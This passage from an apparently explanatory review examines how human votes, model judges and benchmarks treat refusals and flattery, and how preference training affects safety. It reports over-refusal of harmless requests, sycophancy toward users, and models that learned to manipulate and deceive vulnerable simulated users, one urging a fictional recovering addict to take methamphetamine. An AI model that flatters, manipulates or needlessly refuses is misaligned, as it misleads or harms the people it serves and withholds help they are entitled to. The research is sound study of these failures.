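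Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but also refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete on risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that if every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated in favour of the proprietary ones.

If they are right, part of the rating gap between a strict model and a permissive one reflects their refusal policies rather than the quality of their answers. A weak model can look closer to a strong one than it is because it wins when the strong one declines to answer. The inference about market shares is less certain, because Arena users compare free answers from models whose names they cannot see, while a paying customer may also care about price, privacy or legal risk. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers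 might prefer the stricter model.

### Whether a refusal was right

A vote record contains the prompt, the two answers and the voter's choice, but not the voter's reason or what the voter would have done with the help. A locksmith and a burglar could ask the same question about a lock, get the same refusal and both vote against it. The votes would not include those of anyone the burglar went on to rob.

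Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse, and readers cannot tell from the study which refusals were mistakes. The moderation filter is only a rough guide to that. *EvalTree* notes that such filters can miss many toxic requests, so some of the unflagged prompts may have deserved a refusal. A flagged prompt may also be harmless, such as a request for a violent scene in a novel. To find out whether a refusal was right, someone has to read the request and judge it against a stated policy.

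Arena's voters are also volunteers, and some are testing models instead of seeking help. Someone who sends a dangerous request to see which model will answer it may vote for the one that does, without intending to use the answer. Such a vote is a poor guide to what ordinary users want, but it counts as much as any other in the rating.

Still, a vote against a refusal is often a fair complaint. In Pasch's data, 70% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals were unflagged, including requests for light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Someone who asks for such a joke has good reason to prefer a model that tells it over one that refuses. Voters penalized refusals of prompts like these most, which suggests that their votes carry information about over-refusal.

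Part of the refusal penalty therefore reflects a real fault in the model, which a developer would miss by attributing the whole penalty to voters' taste for harmful content. But on flagged prompts, voters also preferred the other answer about four times as often as they preferred the refusal. The penalty combines reasonable complaints with votes for answers that a model should not give, and its size does not show how much comes from each.

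### Early evidence that raters reward agreement

Flattery is harder for voters to notice than a refusal, especially when they are the ones being flattered. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) provided early evidence that raters and reward models sometimes prefer flattery to the truth.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" reports tests of five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions in one such test. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

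Sharma and colleagues used 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data to test whether human choices could have encouraged flattery. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest.

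Truthful answers also had an advantage in this data, so raters were not simply choosing flattery. The difficulty arises when truth and agreement conflict and the rater cannot tell which answer is correct. To study this case, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared corrections with sycophantic answers, each chosen as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

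The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder.

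The crowdworkers were judging someone else's conversation, so they had no false belief of their own to defend. A user who holds the misconception might find the sycophantic answer even more appealing, although the experiment did not test this. The sycophantic answers were also designed to be unusually persuasive. The results show that careful raters can be misled, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary data.

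The effect on training was mixed. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic was training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. Using the same reward model to choose the best of several answers reduced two forms. A reward model prompted to favor truthful answers reduced sycophancy more, so the ordinary one was leaving some in place.

Later work supports the view that votes are only part of the cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every version with further training. That training includes learning from example answers as well as from preferences, so the result does not show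 that preference votes alone produced the behaviour.

### People prefer the adviser who takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied flattery that involves no factual error. They call it social sycophancy, meaning that a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. They measured how often 11 models did this, then ran three experiments with 2,405 people.

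The measurements used three sets of prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action more often than people did, by a reported 48%. This figure appears to be in percentage points, since the paper's chart shows differences from a human rate of 39%. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, although the forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including lying and forging a signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47%.

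These rates count only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that was about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Most answers took no explicit side, so the models explicitly endorsed well under half of all the harmful acts. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are also old. Anthropic described the models it had released by December 2025 as its least sycophantic to date, according to the Associated Press (2026).

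In the first two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. Each read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

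Participants who received the sycophantic replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the live chats. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and 10% in the live chats. In the written messages, 50% of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

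The same participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first experiment and the live chats, they also reported trusting the sycophantic model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Telling participants that a person or an AI had written the reply changed how much they liked it, but not how it affected their judgement.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so these results do not give a win rate. They do suggest which kind people would vote for if they compared both in a conflict of their own. A developer who used those votes to choose between models could pick the one that makes users less willing to apologise.

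### Preferences as evidence of users' interests

There is a serious case for taking these preferences at face value. Users know their own circumstances better than a developer or a Reddit forum does. A person who blames themselves too much may need reassurance, and a model that criticised everyone would be a poor adviser. In the live experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so some participants may have owed nobody an apology.

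The experiments also had no neutral condition. They compared replies that endorsed the user with replies that disapproved, so part of the difference could come from people feeling guilty after criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that readers often took it as approval.

The choice of human comparison is also open to dispute. Shaoshuai Meng, a researcher at Peking University, raised questions about method and interpretation in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In a passage that the blogger Simanaitis (2026) quotes, Meng calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training signals from users. In their reply, published under the same title, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is ideal, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They had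 used outsiders with no stake in the conflict as their baseline, and their findings held when they replaced the forum's judgements with those of crowdworkers.

People's preferences are better evidence of their interests when they understand what they are choosing. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) objects that research on sycophancy has generally not examined how people perceive the answers. Cheng and colleagues did examine this, and participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford's account of the study (2026) reports that users could not tell when a model was being overly agreeable. The models rarely said outright that the user was right. When one user asked about having pretended to their girlfriend that they were unemployed for two years, a model replied in measured, academic language that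 the behaviour seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

If someone knowingly chooses encouragement, that preference is worth respecting. But a high rating is weaker evidence that an answer served the person if they wanted an outside opinion and mistook encouragement for one. Cheng and colleagues recorded participants' ratings and intentions right after the exchange. They did not follow up to see whether participants' relationships suffered or whether they still thought well of the advice later.

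## What model judges and chat benchmarks leave out

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers who want to test every new version of a model often use a model judge and a fixed set of prompts instead. AlpacaEval, one such benchmark, can score a model in under three minutes for less than $10.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Source of the prompts | What the judge compares each answer with |
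|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | Written by researchers | Another model's answer, or nothing (a score from 1 to 10) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | Five existing datasets | An answer from GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Arena users | An answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | Logged conversations with ChatGPT | Answers from three models, or nothing (a score from 1 to 10) |

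### Prompts that test ability

These benchmarks use prompts chosen to measure ability. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, by first sorting 200,000 prompts from Arena into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as complexity and a need for technical accuracy. Topics like game development and mathematical proofs scored highly. The team took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics and made sure none contained offensive content.

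To build *WildBench*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) started with about a million conversations and removed the toxic ones, because they were more interested in capabilities than in content moderation. They also found that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of Arena-Hard. MT-Bench has categories for writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding and two areas of general knowledge, but none for safety. AlpacaEval draws partly on Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data, but AlpacaEval's developers say it measures only how well a model follows instructions.

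Types of prompts that a benchmark leaves out don't affect its overall win rate. A model could therefore start helping with harmful requests while its Arena-Hard or WildBench score changes little or not at all. Removing toxic prompts probably removes some borderline ones too, such as requests for violent fiction, so these scores may also miss over-refusal.

### The judge's instructions

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tell the MT-Bench judge to consider factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", but they don't list harm. A complete answer to a harmful request could do well on all six factors, while a refusal offers little depth or detail.

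The WildBench judge uses a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each task. For example, it checks whether an essay on the G20 summit has more than 1,200 words and includes ancient Indian history, as the user asked. When the judge grades an answer on its own, a score of 3 or 4 means that the answer is poor and does not meaningfully help the user solve the problem, which, taken literally, describes any refusal, including a correct one.

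The Arena-Hard judge writes its own solution first, then rates on a five-point scale which answer is better and by how much. The AlpacaEval judge picks the output it prefers, and version 2.0 uses the probability of each choice instead of a win or loss.

Some of the researchers acknowledge the lack of safety testing. Zheng and colleagues write that their paper "largely neglects safety" and suggest that a different judge prompt could measure harmlessness. AlpacaEval's developers advise against using it to decide whether to release a model. They add that a small gap between ChatGPT and the best open models does not mean those models are ready for deployment. Li and colleagues list Arena-Hard's technical slant and its lack of non-English and multi-turn prompts as limitations, but not its lack of safety prompts.

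At least two of the four benchmarks are still in use. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) calls Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval popular, and most of its study uses Arena-Hard's second version, which adds 250 creative-writing prompts. AlpacaEval's public leaderboard, however, has not been updated since December 2024 and lists no leading models from 2025 or 2026, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software company Klu. Developers can still run the test themselves with the toolkit EvalScope, although it does not support the length-corrected version, according to its *alpaca eval* page. It is less clear whether developers still report MT-Bench or WildBench scores.

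### How model judges treat refusals

Arena users penalise refusals heavily, so a model judge that imitated them would do the same. Pasch (2025) tested this in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* by giving the comparisons from his Arena study to two model judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, with the MT-Bench instructions. The win rates below count a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Ethical refusals won / tied / lost | Win rate of ethical refusals | Win rate of technical refusals | Win rate of normal answers |
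|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena users | 8% / 41% / 51% | 28.5% | 35.5% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31% / 19% / 50% | 40.5% | 34.0% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% / 15% / 58% | 34.5% | 28.5% | 51.5% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were. That ratio overstates the difference, because the model judges declared far fewer ties, which gave every type of answer more wins. GPT-4o picked the other answer over an ethical refusal about as often as users did, but it often picked the refusal where users had voted for a tie. With ties counted as half a win, ethical refusals scored 12 points higher with GPT-4o than with users, and 6 points higher with Llama.

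Technical refusals did not gain in the same way, so the judges were not simply more tolerant of unhelpful answers. Users rated ethical refusals below technical ones, and both model judges reversed that order. Pasch suggests that developers train models to decline unethical requests, and that the models then reward the same behaviour when judging. The judges' instructions did not mention harm, which fits this explanation, but he did not test it.

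In a regression similar to the one in Pasch's first study, an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by about 30 points when users judged, 20 when Llama judged and 9 when GPT-4o judged. By these figures, a model that needlessly refused a tenth of its prompts would lose about 3 points of overall win rate when users judged, but less than 1 point when GPT-4o did.

GPT-4o was probably lenient toward refusals even where a refusal was wrong, although the study does not separate refusals of harmful prompts from refusals of harmless ones. In Pasch's earlier analysis of the same data, about 70% of the refused prompts had passed a moderation filter, and users preferred the refusal on those prompts 7% of the time. If GPT-4o had preferred it there at the same rate, it would have had to prefer the refusal on about 87% of the flagged prompts to reach its overall figure of 31%.

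Human votes therefore tend to hide harmful compliance, because a model gains votes when it stops refusing, while model judges can hide over-refusal, because they penalize needless refusals less than human voters do. Pasch's two model judges are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Both model judges rated ethical refusals well below normal answers, so a model could score higher by refusing less. Model judges can also miss harmful compliance. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that gave step-by-step instructions in response to a Telugu prompt about running a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. The judge found the answer acceptable because it included a discussion of ethics.

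### Agreement with people on average

The main argument for model judges is that they agree with people. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert raters 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. This is good evidence that GPT-4 can stand in for a human rater on prompts like those in MT-Bench.

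The MT-Bench result is weak evidence of how well judges assess refusals, which are too rare to affect average agreement much. Ethical refusals appeared in at most 5.3% of Pasch's comparisons, so a judge could disagree with users on every one of them and lose only about 5 points of overall agreement. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) makes the broader point that the MT-Bench result does not establish a judge's reliability for every domain or level of risk.

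Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on 10 maths questions. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements, sometimes on problems it could solve by itself. When the researchers gave it a reference solution, the errors fell to 3 of 20.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that human ratings often come from vague instructions, so a judge that matches them may not be measuring the intended quality. They also cite evidence that model judges often score by a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt. Pasch's two judges had the same instructions, yet one penalised ethical refusals about twice as much as the other.

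### Length and formatting

Human and model judges both tend to favour long answers. AlpacaEval's developers found that a rule that always picks the longer answer matched the majority of human raters 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a single human rater and 69.2% for the benchmark's original GPT-4 judge. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. When they asked it to be concise, its win rate fell to 23%.

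Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that each contained a list and padded them with a reworded copy of that list. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including length, and found that even strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly susceptible to several.

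Evaluators can correct for length and formatting by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(r_A - r_B + \sum_j \beta_j z_j\Big)$$

Here r is a model's rating, z<sub>j</sub> is the difference between the two answers on feature j, and β<sub>j</sub> is the effect of that feature on the judge's choices. As before, σ gives a probability. Setting every z<sub>j</sub> to zero predicts what the judge would choose if the answers had the same length and format.

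Arena-Hard's style control is a regression that adjusts for answer length and the density of headers, bold text and lists. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a similar regression that adjusts for length but not formatting, and also accounts for the prompt. WildBench uses a simpler rule that counts a slight win as a tie if the winning answer is much longer.

Corrections for length and style work well for their purpose. AlpacaEval's length correction raised the correlation between its ranking and Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. On Arena-Hard, asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the extra detail no longer helped: the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7.

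But a correction removes only the effects of the features in the equation, which don't include harm or refusal. If a model gives dangerous instructions in an answer as long and as neatly formatted as its rival's, every z<sub>j</sub> is zero and the correction changes nothing. In RSI Arena, for example, the MiniMax-trained model gave more harmful help, and its rating still rose after this kind of correction.

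Length control could make over-refusal slightly harder to see. Refusals are usually short, so the correction removes the part of their penalty that comes from length. Most of the penalty would remain, since Pasch's regression held length constant and still found a large penalty among users. An evaluator could add refusal as another feature, but that would remove its effect from the rating without showing which refusals were mistakes.

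### The choice of opponent

AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks save money by comparing every model with a single opponent, called an anchor. The choice of anchor affects how far apart two models appear. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if the anchor is as strong as B, then B beats it 50% of the time and A beats it 60% of the time. If the anchor is so weak that B beats it 95% of the time, A beats it 96.6% of the time, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.6.

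AlpacaEval originally compared chat models against an older OpenAI model, which GPT-4 beat 95.3% of the time. Its developers later replaced that baseline with GPT-4 Turbo to make the test harder.

A very strong anchor causes a similar problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of the newer Arena-Hard, with five judges. They compared each ranking with one based on all 231 pairs of models, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation was highest (0.957) when the anchor was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B and lowest (0.818) when it was OpenAI's o3.

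OpenAI's o3 was also the strongest model in the set. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts were of almost no use for comparing the others. The choice of anchor changed the correlation with Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, which was at least as much as the choice of judge changed it.

An unsuitable anchor also makes small differences harder to detect. If one model is better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference reliably. Many prompts produce the same verdict for both models, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimate that the full test would need about 1,012 prompts with the most informative anchor and 1,372 with o3, while the benchmark has 750.

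They advise using a natural opponent where one exists. When testing for a safety regression, this is the version that the new model would replace. With any other opponent, the result also depends on how often that opponent refuses.

### A judge's accuracy by category

Like a chat model, a judge can score well on average but poorly on safety. RewardBench tests judges and reward models on pairs of answers where the better one is already known. Its four categories are chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used it to test three small Qwen 3 models as judges, showing them each pair in both orders.

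They compared a plain prompt with two ways to improve a judge. One let the model reason before it answered, and the other gave it a rubric, which is a short list of criteria for the type of prompt. The averages below give the four categories equal weight.

| Judge | Average accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B, plain prompt | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, with reasoning | 77.9% | 71.7% |
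| Qwen 3 1.7B, with rubric | 71.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, plain prompt | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| Qwen 3 4B, with reasoning | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, with rubric | 84.0% | 95.3% |

Reasoning raised the 1.7B model's average by about 10 points but barely changed its accuracy on safety. A developer who chose by the average would pick reasoning over the rubric for both models and get the judge that made more mistakes on safety. The smallest model (0.6B) averaged 62.0% with reasoning but scored 48.1% on safety, slightly worse than guessing.

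Jayarao and colleagues say the rubrics worked because safety judgements depend on a specific policy. Their safety rubrics describe a correct refusal and penalise refusals of safe prompts; the MT-Bench instructions mention neither. However, they wrote separate rubrics for each part of RewardBench, so the gains may be smaller on other prompts. The models were also much smaller than the judges developers normally use, and the 4B model was already far more accurate on safety than the 1.7B model.

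## Training experiments that measured preference and safety together

Voters and model judges sometimes favour the less safe answer, but this doesn't show that training a model to win more comparisons makes it less safe. To find out, researchers have to measure both preference and safety in the same model before and after training. RSI Arena did this for ten models in September and October 2026.

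### Ten models and two rounds of voting

Huang and colleagues gave all ten agents the same base model, which had about 30 billion parameters and had not yet learned to end its answers. Each agent had up to six days and 1,000 hours of GPU time for the first stage, and chose its own data and methods. The researchers promised the agents a bonus for doing well on hidden tests and with human evaluators, but the instructions did not mention safety. All ten agents first trained the model on example answers, and six then did preference tuning with public data.

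In the second stage, each agent received the votes from 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model. Four agents turned the votes into pairs for preference tuning. Four others trained their models to imitate the winning answers, and GPT-6 Astra wrote corrected answers and trained its model on them.

Each stage had its own voting site, and only the reference model, NVIDIA's chat version of the base model, appeared on both. Huang and colleagues subtracted the reference model's rating from each model's rating in the same stage, then compared the two gaps.

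Adjusting the ratings for length and formatting cut the gain over the reference from 305 points to 172 for the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That model's median answer had grown from 61 to 508 tokens (words or parts of words).

The table shows how each model changed between the two stages. Lower scores are safer on both tests.

| Agent that trained the model | Change in rating against the reference | Harmful help (StrongREJECT) | Risk (FORTRESS) |
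|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | 12.2 → 1.2 | 32.4 → 38.0 |
| Step 5 Preview | +98 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.9 → 17.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | 2.6 → 24.5 | 43.0 → 43.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +60 | 31.4 → 24.3 | 36.2 → 40.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45 | 43.6 → 36.2 | 53.2 → 51.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | +10 | 34.4 → 32.9 | 55.3 → 55.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | +9 | 1.2 → 1.7 | 34.8 → 29.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | 1.2 → 0.6 | 57.3 → 49.2 |
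| Kimi K3 | −13 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 18.9 → 15.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −14 | 1.2 → 0.3 | 23.1 → 33.0 |

The DeepSeek-trained model's rating rose the most, and it gave much less harmful help on StrongREJECT. The MiniMax-trained model's rating also rose, but it gave far more harmful help. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the change in rating and the change in safety score is −0.26 for StrongREJECT and +0.27 for FORTRESS. With so few models, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.65 in either direction to stand out from chance, so the rating changes gave almost no indication of whether safety had improved or worsened. The largest rise in FORTRESS risk, 9.9 points, was in a model whose rating fell.

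The two safety tests also support opposite conclusions about some models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote a new system prompt (standing instructions) that told its model never to refuse a harmless request. The model's StrongREJECT score still fell, which indicates better safety, but its FORTRESS risk rose by 5.6 points.

The Step-trained model gained 98 points, while both safety scores and the length of its answers barely changed. It had refused 22.8% of the harmless FORTRESS prompts in the first stage, so fewer needless refusals could explain the gain, but the published second-stage scores do not include refusals of harmless prompts.

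### How much the votes explain

Some of the gains could be due to chance. In the first stage, the 95% interval for the reference model's rating was 210 points wide. If the published ratings are treated as independent, the MiniMax-trained model's gain has a standard error of about 66 points, roughly the size of the gain. The DeepSeek-trained model's gain is more than twice its standard error. An error in the reference model's rating would shift all ten gains by the same amount, so the differences between agents are more reliable than the gains.

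Even a real gain may not have come from the votes, because every agent also had three more days of training. MiniMax M3.1 Flash ignored the votes, yet its model gained more than the models of seven of the nine agents that used them. The experiment had no control group that received the extra time without the votes. Each agent ran only once, and all started from the same base model.

The second stage of MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained the model on its own best answers, first to public chat prompts and finally to maths problems, and measured progress by maths accuracy. The model became worse at following required answer formats. This narrow training may also have weakened its refusals, but nobody has tested that. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken refusals.

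Differences in training data may also explain why the models' safety varied so much in the first stage. The Kimi and GLM agents each trained a model on more than 900,000 examples from Tülu 3, a public collection that includes refusals of harmful requests. Those models scored 1.0 and 1.2 on StrongREJECT. The Gemini agent began with 15,000 examples from Tülu 3 and another public set, and its model scored 43.6. All three agents then used preference tuning, so that step alone cannot explain the gap. The runs also differed in other ways, including how many model weights the agents trained.

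### Training on general preferences

Controlled experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of preference tuning. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju trained four open models of up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Before and after training, they tested each model on toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy.

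On average, the models became 31% better at judging whether behaviour was ethical, and their toxicity hardly changed. But their agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, their truthfulness fell by 25% and they leaked 12% more private information. Although some of the comparisons came from raters who were judging harm, they did not protect against kinds of harm that the raters had not been asked to consider.

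Those models are now old, but newer work has found a similar conflict in role-play. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained only on example dialogues with models that also had one of three forms of preference tuning. They measured role-play with a benchmark that tests skills such as knowing the character and imitating its style, and safety with multiple-choice questions about offensive and biased content. Higher scores are better on both.

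| Model | Training | Role-play | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Examples only | 0.593 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 8B | Examples, then DPO | 0.614 | 0.475 |
| Llama 3 8B | Examples, then ORPO | 0.632 | 0.482 |
| Llama 3 8B | Examples, then SimPO | 0.617 | 0.390 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Examples only | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Examples, then DPO | 0.684 | 0.597 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | Examples, then ORPO | 0.675 | 0.654 |
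| Mistral Nemo 12B | Examples, then SimPO | 0.599 | 0.598 |

DPO, ORPO and SimPO all made Llama better at role-play and less safe. On Mistral, only DPO had this effect, while ORPO slightly improved both scores and SimPO lowered both. Whether better role-play came with reduced safety therefore depended on the model and the method.

Role-play quality and safety conflict partly because a convincing villain says offensive things. When Tang and colleagues raised the share of villains' lines in Llama's training dialogues from zero to half, without any preference tuning, the model's role-play improved and its safety declined.

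The experiments also showed that a developer can avoid the conflict between role-play and safety. The proposed method has the model predict safety and role-play scores for its reply before writing it, and adds training on safe replies to risky questions put to villain characters. This raised Llama's role-play score to 0.633 and its safety score to 0.649, both higher than with examples alone. On Mistral, the full method raised safety to 0.722 but lowered role-play to 0.644.

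The study measured role-play with a score rather than a win rate, so it does not show which models people would have preferred. Its safety questions also test whether a model can recognise offensive or biased content, which is easier than avoiding it during role-play.

### How training on refusals can reduce refusals

Preference tuning can make a model less safe even when every comparison favours a refusal. Razin, Malladi and colleagues explained how in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), a study of direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

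$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here y<sup>+</sup> is the preferred answer and y<sup>−</sup> the rejected one, π is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and π<sub>0</sub> is that probability before training. The constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

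The formula depends only on the difference between the two terms in the square brackets. Training can therefore improve on its objective while making the preferred answer less likely, if the rejected answer's likelihood falls even more sharply. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the formula does not control which ones.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a harmful prompt. Two are refusals, and the training data favours refusal A over refusal B because A is more polite.

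| Answer | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (preferred) | 40% | 30% |
| Refusal B (rejected) | 40% | 10% |
| Harmful help | 20% | 60% |

The model was equally likely to give A or B before training and is now three times as likely to give A as B. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.64, which counts as progress. But the model's total refusal rate has fallen from 80% to 40%.

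Training a model to prefer refusal A to refusal B tends to make both less likely, because the two share much of their wording and have similar representations inside the model. Razin and colleagues call the fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". In a simple test, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply increased the probability of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse harmful prompts, using pairs of answers the model had written itself. For most of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training cut the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The researchers also developed a score for how similar the model's representations of two answers are. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar by this score largely prevented the drop in refusals.

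Most of the training pairs did not compare a refusal with harmful help, which is the comparison that matters. A developer who checked only whether the model had learned to rank A above B would therefore have missed the problem.

### Training on a safe answer against an unsafe one

DPO tends to work better when the pairs contrast safe with unsafe behaviour. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels the more helpful answer and the safer one separately. They used only the safety labels. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and a second model judge measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer.

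| Model | Win rate before → after DPO | Unsafe answers before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 40.2% → 44.2% | 73.3% → 57.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9% → 73.7% | 66.8% → 11.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.8% → 69.2% | 67.5% → 26.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.1% → 75.8% | 32.2% → 20.6% |

Win rates rose and unsafe answers fell in all four models. The two measures are related, which partly explains this result, because the judge compared the answers for safety. A judge that compared only helpfulness might have given different win rates.

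The size of the improvement also depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues found that as ordinary DPO training continued, a few pairs came to dominate each update, and the model stopped improving at ranking new pairs. Their version limits the influence of those pairs. With the same data and labels, it reduced Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers to 4.5%, versus 26.6% for ordinary DPO.

The choice of judge can reverse the result on some prompts. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts, DPO reduced Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers from 87.5% to 41.0% according to one judge, but increased them from 23.5% to 28.5% according to another.

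### Feedback from a small group of users

In other experiments, the problem comes from the users giving feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train chat models on ratings from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-style conversations and help with bookings. Some of these users gave high ratings to answers that manipulated or deceived them.

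The models learned to give such answers. In one conversation, a trained model told a fictional recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the working week. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else.

Dividing the test prompts by topic might not reveal this misbehavior, because the model can treat two users differently when they ask about the same thing. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed little change, since their prompts did not resemble the conversations in which the model misbehaved. Adding safety data to the training, or using a model judge to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

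The simulated users revealed enough about themselves for the model to tell them apart. Real people may be harder to tell apart, but a chatbot that keeps a record of earlier conversations could have a great deal of information about the person rating it.

### Training for warmth

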